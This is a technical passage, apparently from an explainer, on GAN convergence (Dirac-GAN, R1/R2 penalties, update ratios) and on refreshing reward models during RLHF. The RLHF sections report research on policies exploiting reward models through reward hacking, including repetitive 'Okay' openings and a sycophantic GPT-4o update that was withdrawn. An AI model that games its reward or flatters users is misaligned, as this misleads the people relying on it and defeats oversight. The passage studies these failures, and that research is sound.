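The squared distance from equilibrium, $\theta^2 + \psi^2$, stays constant because its rate of change is $2\theta\psi - 2\psi\theta = 0$, so the pair $(\theta, \psi)$ circles the equilibrium forever. The original GAN loss multiplies both speeds by the same factor, so the pair follows the same circle at a different speed.

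Suppose training starts at $\theta = 1$ and $\psi = 0$. The discriminator learns to give 1 a lower score than 0, so its slope becomes negative and the generator moves down towards 0. The slope is steepest, at $-1$, when the generator reaches 0, so the generator continues to $-1$. The slope then becomes positive and pushes the generator back.

When $\theta = 0$, the generator is perfect. The real and generated samples are both 0, so every slope gives them the same score and the discriminator is as good as any other. Retraining it on current samples would not change it, yet its slope pushes the generator away from the right answer. The discriminator's loss depends only on its scores at the samples, whereas the generator follows the slope around them, so even a fully up-to-date judge can push the generator in the wrong direction.

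Real training takes finite steps, which can push the parameters away from equilibrium. If both parameters update simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies their distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1.01}$, so the distance grows about 145-fold over 1,000 steps. A smaller step size slows this growth but does not stop it. The distance grows by about 37 per cent per lap at a step size of 0.1 and by about 3 per cent at 0.01, where each lap takes ten times as many steps. Mescheder and colleagues found stable cycles with no sign of convergence when the two players took turns, as they do in most GANs.

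Retraining the discriminator more often does not help here. With four discriminator updates for each generator update, a cycle takes about 31 rounds instead of 63, but the generator still swings between roughly 1 and $-1$. With more than 400 discriminator updates for each generator update, the cycles grow. Giving the two players different learning rates did not help either. Training this discriminator to completion is also impossible, because whenever $\theta$ is not 0, a steeper slope separates the real and generated samples better.

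### Penalising a steep discriminator

The circling stops if the discriminator pays a cost for being steep. With a penalty of $(\gamma/2)\psi^2$ in its loss, its equation becomes

$$\frac{d\psi}{dt} = -\theta - \gamma\psi$$

The squared distance now changes at the rate $-2\gamma\psi^2$, so it shrinks whenever the discriminator has a nonzero slope. The penalty works like friction on a swing. It acts most strongly as the generator passes the real point, where the slope is steepest and ordinary training does not reduce it.

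At a step size of 0.1, a penalty with $\gamma = 1$ multiplies the distance by about 0.954 per step on average. The table shows how much of the starting distance remains after 100 simultaneous updates from $\theta = 1$ and $\psi = 0$.

| Penalty strength $\gamma$ | Distance remaining |
|---|---|
| 0 | 164% |
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.04% |
| 10 | 37% |

For this loss, the rotation disappears once $\gamma$ reaches 2. At $\gamma = 10$, the discriminator stays so flat that the generator barely moves. *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Durr, Mroueh and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern in a simplified GAN with eight clusters of data. The generator kept switching between clusters under a weak gradient penalty, converged slowly under a strong one, and covered all eight clusters efficiently under an intermediate one.

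For a full-sized GAN, Mescheder and colleagues proposed two versions of the penalty. $R_1$ applies to real samples and $R_2$ to generated ones:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\big] \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}\big[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\big]$$

Here $\nabla_x D(x)$ is the discriminator's slope with respect to every pixel. Both penalties reduce to $(\gamma/2)\psi^2$ in the Dirac-GAN.

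The toy example applies to photographs because they probably lie on a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values, and most changes to the pixels lead off it. If a generator matched the photographs exactly, the discriminator's ordinary loss would depend only on its scores on that surface. The discriminator could keep a steep slope pointing off the surface without raising its loss, and that slope would push the generator off the surface too.

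### Which methods converge

Mescheder and colleagues studied which training methods converge when training starts close to the equilibrium. They found that the answer depends on whether the data spread through the whole space or lie on a lower-dimensional surface.

| Method | Data fill the space | Data may lie on a thin surface |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN, no penalty | Converges | Not always |
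| Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) | Not always | Not always |
| WGAN-GP | Not always | Not always |
| DRAGAN | Converges | Not always |
| Noise added to the discriminator's inputs | Converges | Converges |
| Consensus optimisation | Converges | Converges |
| $R_1$ or $R_2$ penalty | Converges | Converges |

A WGAN limits how steep the discriminator can be, but still allows a slope at the equilibrium. WGAN-GP and DRAGAN use gradient penalties that pull the slope towards a fixed value above zero, so the discriminator's gradient also keeps changing a generator that is already correct. Consensus optimisation penalises the size of both players' gradients, but in larger networks this can cause training to settle at points that are not equilibria.

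A WGAN may not converge if its discriminator gets a fixed number of updates for each generator update, but it does converge if the discriminator trains to completion every time. In the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator's best slope jumps from one end of its permitted range to the other as the generator crosses 0, and a fixed number of small updates cannot keep up.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an alternative loss in which the generator maximises $\log D(G(z))$. With this loss, the Dirac-GAN converges if the steps are infinitely small. But its distance from the equilibrium shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, so getting ten times closer takes about a hundred times as long. With simultaneous steps of any finite size, training does not converge locally.

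These results only partly predict how well GANs train in practice. WGAN-GP has worked well on images, which Mescheder and colleagues acknowledged but did not explain. In their tests on two-dimensional data, $R_1$ and $R_2$ did only slightly better than training without a penalty. The difference was much larger on images, where unpenalised GANs soon collapsed, while $R_1$ allowed stable training on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, still lists input noise and penalties that pull the slope to zero as the two ways to ensure local convergence.

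### A discriminator that is too far ahead

A generator can also fail because its discriminator is too good. In the earlier example with outputs A and B, a discriminator that retrained fully after each small move by the generator led it to the right mix, but the real and generated outputs in that example overlapped. When real and generated images lie on two thin surfaces in a space of many dimensions, the surfaces barely overlap, even if the images look alike.

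In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) proved that under these conditions a perfect discriminator exists and is flat around almost every real and generated sample. It outputs 1 on and near the real data and 0 on and near the fakes. Moving a fake slightly does not change its score, so the generator gets no gradient to learn from. The Jensen–Shannon divergence provides no gradient either, because it stays at its maximum of $\log 2$ however close the two surfaces are.

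Most discriminators are imperfect, so Arjovsky and Bottou also bounded the gradient that the generator receives from one that is nearly perfect. If the discriminator's scores and slopes are within $\varepsilon$ of the perfect ones, the gradient of the original generator loss is smaller than

$$M\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

where $M$ measures how strongly the generator's outputs respond to its weights. The gradient therefore vanishes as the discriminator improves. With the original loss, an engineer has to choose between a discriminator that is inaccurate and one that teaches the generator nothing.

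To test this, they trained a DCGAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 updates, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose samples looked very good. After 4,000 discriminator updates, the generator's gradient had shrunk by up to a factor of 100,000.

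The $\log D$ loss avoids the vanishing gradient, but its gradient can grow too large. Suppose the real data are at 0, the fake is at 1, and the discriminator's output falls from near 1 to near 0 along an S-shaped curve centred halfway between them. The table shows the gradient at the fake as the curve gets steeper.

| Steepness of the curve | Score of the fake | Gradient, original loss | Gradient, $\log D$ loss |
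|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 9.9 |
| 40 | 0.000000002 | 0.00000008 | 40 |

In this example, the large gradient at least points towards the real data. In a real network, the $\log D$ gradient is a tiny slope divided by a tiny score, so small errors in either can change it completely. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that if those errors are independent random noise, the gradient has infinite variance and favours no direction. They conceded that independence was too strong an assumption, but in their experiments the gradients grew larger and noisier as the discriminator trained, and updates using them made the samples noticeably worse.

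One proposed remedy is to add noise to both real and generated samples, which spreads the two surfaces they lie on until the surfaces overlap. It also stops the Dirac-GAN from circling. But in their 2026 work on continuous adversarial flow models, Lin and colleagues pointed out that the generator then learns a noisy version of the data. Their method divides the generator's path from noise to image into very short moves, which should reduce the vanishing gradient problem. They found that it could train properly without gradient penalties.

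### Update ratios and learning rates

Engineers therefore have to balance how often they update each network. With too few discriminator updates, the generator learns from an outdated or inaccurate judge, while too many can leave it with no usable gradient. Cao, So and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Adversarial Training Improves PINNs*, measured both effects in networks that solve equations from physics. The discriminator received the solver's errors as fake samples and zero error as the only real sample, so the target was a single point, as in the Dirac-GAN. They varied the ratio of generator to discriminator updates from 1,000:1 to 1:1,000 on one standard equation. The final error was lowest at intermediate ratios and rose towards both ends.

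The best ratio of discriminator to generator updates differs between networks. In Durr and colleagues' simplified GAN, more discriminator updates prevented mode collapse. A generator produces all its outputs with the same weights, so they tend to move together, and the discriminator has to locate the middle of a cluster precisely before its gradient can split the cluster. Preventing collapse took more discriminator updates when the outputs were more strongly tied together.

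A fixed ratio also doesn't adjust to changes during training. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which trains language models alongside a discriminator, updates the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest outputs falls below a threshold. *Deciding When to Switch* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) develops a statistical rule for the same decision. While the discriminator trains, the rule scores fresh pairs of real and generated samples and multiplies the scores into a running product. The product tends to grow if the discriminator tells the pairs apart better than a set level. Training switches to the generator once the product passes a threshold or the discriminator reaches a maximum number of updates. A second running product determines when to switch back.

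On synthetic data and image benchmarks, the rule matched or beat the best fixed ratio under several GAN losses, so engineers may not need to find a ratio by trial and error. Its mathematical guarantee limits how often the evidence triggers a switch too early, but does not ensure that training converges.

Changing the learning rates of the two networks has a similar effect to changing the update ratio. Durr and colleagues found this when they raised the discriminator's learning rate instead of giving it more updates. Both methods can keep the discriminator informative, but the Dirac-GAN shows that neither removes the slope that pushes a correct generator away.

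### R3GAN's loss and its proof

R3GAN adds both gradient penalties to the paired loss, which compares each fake with a real sample. The paired loss helps keep the generator from missing modes but does not stop the circling. Huang and colleagues showed that in the Dirac-GAN this loss differs from the original objective only by a constant, so the two parameters follow the same circles.

They then proved that the paired loss converges locally with either $R_1$ or $R_2$. Very close to the equilibrium, training behaves almost like a linear system, as the Dirac-GAN does. The proof shows that the penalty gradually shrinks every deviation that matters if the learning rate is small enough. It follows Mescheder and colleagues' proof for ordinary GAN losses, with small changes for the paired scores.

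In practice, one penalty was not always enough. On the stacked digits, training with $R_1$ alone diverged early under both the ordinary and the paired loss, and varying $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 100 did not help. In every case, the discriminator's gradient on generated samples exploded. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a powerful discriminator can be flat around the real samples but steep around the generated ones, which are far from the real ones early in training. With both penalties, training was stable under either loss.

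The stable loss let them remove ten features from StyleGAN2, including a measure of variety within each batch, scaling of the learning rate, and a penalty on the generator. The table shows the Fréchet Inception Distance on faces at 256 by 256 pixels after equally short training runs.

| Version | Fréchet Inception Distance |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| StyleGAN2 without the ten features | 12.46 |
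| With the paired loss and both penalties | 11.65 |
| With modern network designs as well | 7.05 |

The new loss accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Most of it came from better networks, which Huang and colleagues say the stable loss made possible. After full training, R3GAN reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. Even with the new loss, Huang and colleagues avoided momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, and normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside a network, because either often made training fail.

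Other researchers have adopted the combination with mixed results. In their first paper on adversarial flow models, Lin and colleagues used the paired loss with both penalties and added a third to stop the scores from drifting, since the paired loss depends only on differences between scores. *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (2026) applied R3GAN's loss to filling gaps in time series and reported a negative result.

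### What "local" leaves unproved

A local convergence proof covers training that starts close enough to the equilibrium. It does not specify how close, or show that training from random weights ever gets there. Huang and colleagues called a start near the equilibrium "highly unlikely early in training". On the stacked digits, training with $R_1$ alone diverged even though it meets the theorem's conditions.

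Both proofs also assume that the generator can reproduce the real distribution exactly and that the discriminator can detect any departure from it. The earlier results on discriminators of limited size make the second assumption doubtful for real images. If the discriminator cannot detect a flaw, training can converge while the generator still produces it.

It is also hard to check whether a large GAN has converged. Mescheder and colleagues used two-dimensional data for their comparisons because they knew of no measure that reliably detects non-convergence in high dimensions. A generator's samples may look good while its weights are still moving around the equilibrium.

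Co-adaptation is guaranteed to prevent both collapse and exploitation only at the equilibrium. A GAN that circles the equilibrium, or never comes near it, has no such guarantee, however often its discriminator retrains. Its generator may still be useful. *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* follows a common practice and evaluates a running average of the generator's weights instead of the latest ones. In the Dirac-GAN, the average of $\theta$ over a full circle is 0, the correct answer, although neither player ever settles there. Neural networks are not linear, so averaging their weights is not guaranteed to give the correct answer.

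## Refreshing the reward model during RLHF

Because reward models need human labels, engineers usually refresh them in rounds instead of after every policy update. Between refreshes, the policy trains against a frozen reward model and can exploit it. But unlike a GAN's discriminator, a reward model is not trained to defeat the policy, so RLHF should avoid some of the instability of GANs.

### The two loops compared

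| | Discriminator | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What a label records | Whether a sample came from the dataset or the generator | Which of two answers a person preferred |
| Cost of a label | Almost nothing | Human time |
| Training goal | Separate the current generator's samples from real data | Predict people's choices |
| Effect of the other model's success | Raises the discriminator's loss | Need not raise the reward model's loss |
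| Correct scores | Change whenever the generator changes | Stay the same |
| Usual time between updates | One or a few generator updates | Often a whole training run |
| Scores once training has succeeded | One half for everything | Still rank better answers higher |

Labels were cheap in early experiments. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of computing cost about $25. Comparing two long chatbot answers takes people much longer than comparing two short clips.

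Two GAN problems carry over to RLHF. A stale reward model gives unreliable scores to answers unlike those that people compared. A reward model that trains only on the newest comparisons can forget what it learned from older ones, and the policy may then return to an exploit that an earlier refresh had removed. StyleGAN2 generators did this when they trained against only the latest classifier.

Endless circling need not carry over, as a small change to the Dirac-GAN shows. Suppose that the ideal answer is the number 0 and that the true quality of an answer $x$ is $-x^2/2$. The policy always outputs $\theta$, and the reward model gives an answer the score $\psi x$. A straight line cannot match the true quality everywhere, but comparisons between answers near $\theta$ pull $\psi$ towards the correct slope there, which is $-\theta$. If the reward model adapts at speed $k$, then

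$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \psi \qquad\qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = -k(\theta + \psi)$$

In the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator's slope changed at the rate $-\theta$, so nothing flattened it as the generator reached the right answer. Here the term $-k\psi$ flattens the slope, acting as friction like a gradient penalty in a GAN. The quantity $k\theta^2 + \psi^2$ shrinks at the rate $2k\psi^2$, and the policy settles at 0. The reward model needs no penalty because people's preferences give it a correct slope to return to.

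Refreshing in rounds can still make training unstable. Suppose we fully refit the reward model each round, then move the policy by $s$ times the slope. Each round multiplies the policy's error by $1 - s$. With $s = 0.5$, the error halves every round. With $s = 2.5$, the policy overshoots so far that the error grows by half every round, even though each refresh gives the exact slope at the current answer. As in the GAN example with outputs A and B, retraining protects the policy only if the policy doesn't move too far before the next refresh.

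A policy can also learn from a reward model however accurate the model becomes, because even a perfect one gives better answers higher scores. In a GAN, by contrast, a perfect discriminator's output is constant around the fakes, so the generator gets no gradient.

### From continuous labelling to weekly batches

Christiano and colleagues compared their continuous labelling with a version that collected all its labels at the start. They used simulated robots and Atari games with built-in scores, and a program labelled the higher-scoring clip as better. The version with only early labels did poorly because its reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, its policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

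They collected labels faster early in training. Once training had run twice as long, labels arrived about half as often. This gave the policy a good reward model from the start and still let the reward model adapt. Because the reward changed during training, they chose reinforcement-learning algorithms that tolerate such changes, and on the robot tasks they adjusted how much the policy explored.

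Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labellers picked the best of four texts. After the initial fit, the system retrained the reward model 19 times during policy training. Each time, it started from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. If labels fell behind schedule, policy training paused.

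Continuous labelling made little difference for story continuations in a positive or descriptive style. With 5,000 labels for each method, raters preferred the two methods equally on positive text and favoured continuous labelling 52 to 48 on descriptive text. These policies stayed at a KL divergence of about 6 or 10 from the original model, which may be why labels on the original model's text were enough.

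Continuous labelling did better on summaries. When each method used 60,000 labels, raters preferred the summaries from continuous labelling for 64 per cent of Reddit posts and 65 per cent of news articles. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because results varied a lot between training runs. On Reddit posts, for example, a policy trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40 per cent of the time.

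Even so, Ziegler and colleagues advised against continuous labelling. Running labelling, reward model training and policy training at the same time made the software complicated and hard to debug, and a poor labeller's work could reach the reward model before anyone noticed. They proposed collecting labels in batches, training the reward model on each batch, and then freezing it while the policy trained.

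Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refreshed the reward model in batches, using models of up to 52 billion parameters. They first tested whether a frozen reward model stayed reliable as policies trained against it. To do this, they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against only the first. The two reward models agreed early in training, but later the second scored the policies lower than the first did, a sign that the policies were exploiting errors particular to the first. Larger reward models were more robust. They warned that the test could miss errors shared by both reward models.

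They blamed a shortage of comparisons between high-scoring answers. In their remedy, iterated online RLHF, they trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers compare its answers. They then added these comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and new policies. RLHF narrows a policy's range of answers, so they collected comparisons of answers from several versions of the policy at once.

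A refresh adds both newer labels and more labels. To separate the two effects, Bai and colleagues trained two policies whose reward models learned from about the same amount of data. The first reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons, mostly between answers from models that had not been through RLHF. The second learned from about 15,000 of these, 15,000 between answers that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and 15,000 between answers from RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. This is good evidence that fresher labels help real users, although it comes from one pair of training runs and covers only helpfulness.

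Ranking answers became harder as the answers improved. The final reward model was right on 74 per cent of held-out pairs from the initial data, 70 per cent of those from the best-of-several data, and 67 per cent of those from the RLHF policies. Crowdworkers' ratings of the refreshed policies still did not match the reward model's predictions.

Fresh comparisons also have to include the kind of answer the policy should give. For harmful requests, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two answers, so the reward model learned what to avoid but not what a thoughtful response looks like. Many early policies answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated response, such as urging the user to seek therapy. Training on more helpfulness prompts partly solved this, and Bai and colleagues planned to ask crowdworkers for the best answer in future.

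By 2023, refreshes had become regular. For *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues collected comparisons for Meta's chat models every week and set aside 1,000 from each batch to test the reward models. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Bai and colleagues also worked on a roughly weekly cycle, and that the Llama 2 team kept 1.5 million open-source comparisons in its training mixture throughout. A test set from the newest batch is useful because its answers come from a recent policy. A reward model can do well on an old test set and still misjudge the policy's current answers.

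### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

These projects showed that refreshing helps, but not whether it ends exploitation or only delays it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. Each experiment had four rounds with the same steps:

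1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold reward model labels the better one.
2. A new reward model trains on the comparisons, starting from the same base model every time.
3. The policy trains against the new reward model for 6,000 steps, with a KL penalty weight of only 0.0001.

They measured gold scores on 2,000 unseen instructions and repeated most settings with eight random seeds. The experiments varied three choices:

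| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | The latest round only, a sample from all rounds of the same total size, or all rounds pooled |
| Which reward to use | The newest reward model, the average score of all the reward models so far, their lowest score, or one model with averaged weights |
| Where the policy starts | The supervised model, the previous round's policy, or a blend of the previous round's starting and final weights |

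The supervised model is the language model after training on example answers and before any reinforcement learning.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the supervised model passed about 200, or a little under one unit per token for answers at the 256-token limit. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept positive gold scores even at high divergence, whichever comparisons their reward models used. Pooling all the comparisons worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200.

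With pooled comparisons and a restarted policy, the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed every round, but most methods improved little after the third round. Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of the two scores, because an average can hide errors among the highest scores, which influence the policy most. In every round, the distributions diverged as the policy moved further from its starting point. They diverged fastest in the first round, but some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

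Combining old and new reward models was less effective than pooling the comparisons. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores or weights did no better overall than using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, taking the average or lowest score came close to the pooled method by the fourth round.

The refresh formula from Gao and colleagues predicts roughly this flattening, with the second round adding $0.69\,\beta d$, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$. But the formula assumes short rounds that each continue from the last policy. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, each round was long enough for the policy to overoptimise, and continuing from the last policy worked worst.

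### Why restarting the policy was safest

Wolf and colleagues compared two sets of runs that both trained reward models on samples from all rounds. When the policy restarted from the supervised model, it improved every round. When it continued from the previous policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with a mean gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of weights gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised badly still did not recover.

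They attributed the failure to recover partly to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the policy produces. If the policy now produces a good kind of answer only once in a million tries, it may never do so during training, so even a corrected reward model cannot reward it.

The KL penalty can make this worse. For policies that started from a blend, the penalty measured distance from the blend instead of the supervised model. The blend already contained part of the previous round's behaviour, so the penalty could help preserve an exploit that the new reward model had learned to score lower.

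A restarted policy has neither problem. It also starts again from answers that the first comparisons covered, and the pooled data include labels on the exploits that earlier policies found. However, every round discards the previous policy's progress. Wolf and colleagues suggested that blending might catch up over more rounds, especially with larger reward models, which did better with it.

Repeated refreshes are not guaranteed to settle down. Ideally, they would reach a reward model that stays the same when engineers retrain it on the answers of a policy optimised against it. A general theorem shows that repeated retraining converges quickly to such a point if the loss is well behaved and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data it faces. Reinforcement learning generally breaks the second condition, because a small change in scores can send the policy to very different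 answers, as in the extreme case of the generator that jumps between all A and all B.

### Pooled comparisons and replay

Pooling comparisons resembles replay in GANs, but old data are safer to reuse in RLHF. A discriminator's correct score for an output depends on how often the current generator produces it, so old fakes can distort the score, as they did in the example with A and B. A person's preference between two answers does not depend on which policy wrote them, so old labels stay valid when the policy changes.

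Much of the benefit of pooling in Wolf and colleagues' experiment probably came from having more data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward models had 4,000 comparisons and the others only 1,000. With the number of comparisons held fixed, sampling from all rounds did only slightly better than using the latest round alone. In the 2022 overoptimisation study, reward models trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Pooling might therefore matter less to a laboratory that collects far more than that in every round.

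Fresh labels helped even without extra data. Reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons prevented the collapse seen in the first round, which also used 1,000 comparisons. This agrees with the result from Bai and colleagues, who also tested equal amounts of data but used real crowdworkers and much larger models.

The simulated labeller limits what the experiment can show, because a policy that exploited the gold model's errors would have appeared to improve. Human raters also make errors, but less consistently. The models were also tiny by current standards, though one four-round run still took about 35 hours on a single graphics processor.

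### Later experiments

Experiments in 2026 tested refreshes in other settings but did not repeat Wolf and colleagues' comparison of design choices. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) used the largest policy of these experiments, a 35-billion-parameter model trained to reply as a counsellor. Its reward model had learned from about 30,000 examples of clinical psychologists' preferences. The policy's reward kept rising, but its score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 late in training. By the end, about 60 per cent of its replies to new conversations began with "Okay".

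In a second run, a language model looked for exploits as they appeared and wrote a penalty for each. Baldo and colleagues then used the 20 exploits from that run to retrain the reward model. They built about 15,000 new pairs, each with one reply that showed at least one of the exploits and a preferred reply that showed none. When they trained a policy against the new reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Most of the exploits this time were different from the original ones.

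This resembles the StyleGAN2 experiment, in which generators that learned to fool old classifiers developed new flaws. The retrained reward model's accuracy on its test set rose only from 78.48 to 78.61 per cent, so an engineer would have learned little from that figure about whether the model had become harder to exploit.

The experiment is a weaker test of refreshing than it may seem, because people did not label the new pairs. A preferred reply had to avoid the listed exploits and score in the top quarter under the old reward model. If the old model overrated a reply for a reason not on the list, the new data could teach the new model the same error. Baldo and colleagues also retrained only once, whereas Wolf and colleagues' reward models needed about three rounds for most of their improvement.

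*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies how the policy influences the next reward model by generating the answers that model is trained on. It treats RLHF as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. As in unrolled GANs, the full gradient for the policy includes a term for how the reward model will change. Standard RLHF omits that term, even when it refreshes the reward model.

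For a simple reward model that learns true quality $U$ directly, they approximated the missing part with a correction to the reward:

$$r(y) - \gamma\,\big(r(y) - U(y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r(y)\|^2$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction, and the last factor measures how much training on answer $y$ would change that answer's score. If the reward model overrates $y$, the correction lowers the reward for $y$ before the next refresh does. Nobody knows $U$ in practice, so Gauthier and colleagues also estimated the correction from how scores changed between the last two versions of the reward model.

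In a simulation with a known best answer, the ordinary policy moved towards that answer and then drifted away, despite thousands of reward-model updates, while the corrected policy reached it. Failure was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality, and a larger one could substantially improve the ordinary method. The reward model in the main simulation trained on only the latest 50 samples, so the result is weak evidence about systems that pool old and new labels.

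They also tested a language model with 1 billion parameters, with another language model supplying the labels. Excluding ties, the version that used the labeller's true preferences beat ordinary refreshing in 63 per cent of comparisons, and the practical version beat it in 55 per cent. Nearly half of the practical version's comparisons were ties. Anticipating the refresh therefore has some value, but most of the gain depended on information that a real system would not have.

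### Which answers to label

A refresh can correct an error only if the labelled answers reveal it. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analysed a simple case with one good answer and $K$ bad ones that the judge overrates. The starting model gives a bad answer with probability $\varepsilon$, and each label corrects the judge's score only for the answer it covers. If the labelled answers come from the starting model, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, because nearly all the labels go to the good answer.

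Suppose there are 100 bad answers and the starting model gives one of them once in 1,000 attempts. Even after 71,000 labels on its answers, there would be a 95 per cent chance that the judge still had enough errors for a strongly optimised policy to end up giving mostly bad answers. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead proposed sampling from a policy already optimised against the faulty judge, with extra weight on its rarer answers. About 1,500 labels would then have a 95 per cent chance of correcting every error.

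The method assumes that true quality stays within a set distance of the judge's score, which is usually impossible to check. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, exploitation persisted after labelling the starting model's answers, but labelling the method's proposed sample reduced it. This supports the reasoning behind iterated RLHF, in which each round of optimisation exposes errors in the judge that the next round of labels can correct.

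*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model in stages without new labels. Each stage gives more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current policy is more likely to produce. This led to a higher final reward than standard RLHF, but reweighting cannot provide information about kinds of answers that nobody has compared.

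The choice of which answers raters compare also matters. If every answer from the current policy has the same fault, comparing two of them provides no information about that fault. A discriminator doesn't have this problem, because its training always includes real data. In RLHF, engineers can pair the policy's answers with those of an older model, as Gauthier and colleagues did in their simulated comparisons.

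An experiment in *Alignment Tampering* (2026) shows what can happen when both answers in a comparison share a fault. The experiment ran for five rounds, pooling comparisons across rounds and restarting the policy each time. In each round, GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts. An unwanted bias grew about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. By then, nearly all of the best policy's answers had the bias, so most new comparisons were between two biased answers. These new comparisons gradually diluted the older ones that had favoured biased answers over unbiased ones. In the fifth round, the bias grew much less and the policy's win rate rose more slowly.

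### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent accounts differ on how much developers rely on refreshing the reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes developers repeatedly updating their preference data and reward models when they use RLHF in production. Dandapanthula and colleagues call iterated RLHF the usual defence against exploitation, but note that every round requires new labels and another training run. Gauthier and colleagues also describe leading systems as iterative, though the examples they cite date from 2022 and 2023.

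Other sources give refreshing a smaller role. In the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert calls the KL penalty the main tool in practice and does not list refreshing among the remedies. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant, uses an existing open 8-billion-parameter reward model and collects no new human labels. None of these sources gives a leading laboratory's current refresh schedule or measures how much refreshing improves that laboratory's models.

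Reward models also play a smaller part in training than they did in 2022. Baldo and colleagues describe automatic checks, such as tests for code, as the standard source of reward, because policies can train against them for much longer. For open-ended tasks, some developers have replaced reward models with language models that grade answers against written criteria.

New feedback can also make a reward worse. Lambert recounts that OpenAI trained its April 2025 update of GPT-4o with an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model agreed with nearly anything users told it, and OpenAI withdrew it three days after release. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and a judge that adapt to each other may settle on a form of exploitation that is harder to detect.

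Some developers have moved closer to the GAN schedule by continually refreshing the reward model. In *CoRe* (2026), a video generator trained against a fixed reward model learned to exploit it. To address this, *CoRe* proposes refitting the reward model on the generator's current samples throughout training.

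## Judges trained alongside the policy

Updating a reward model usually requires new human labels, whereas a discriminator's labels take almost no effort to obtain. Several research groups have therefore added a discriminator, or another judge that keeps learning, to reinforcement learning.

### Turning a discriminator's output into a reward

In an image GAN, the discriminator's gradient shows how to change each pixel. But a language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution. A token cannot change by a small amount, so the gradient cannot pass back through the draw to the model's weights.

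Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, avoids this problem by treating the discriminator's output as a reward. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring sequences of actions more likely, and no gradient has to pass through the draw. The same method works for text or music if each token counts as an action. One version of the reward for a sequence $y$ is

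$$R_{\text{adv}}(y) = -\log(1 - D(y))$$

where $D(y)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $y$ is real. A sequence with an estimate of 0.1 earns 0.11, one with 0.5 earns 0.69, and one with 0.9 earns 2.30. This single number carries less information than a gradient for every pixel, since it doesn't show which token to change.

### Repetitive chords in live accompaniment

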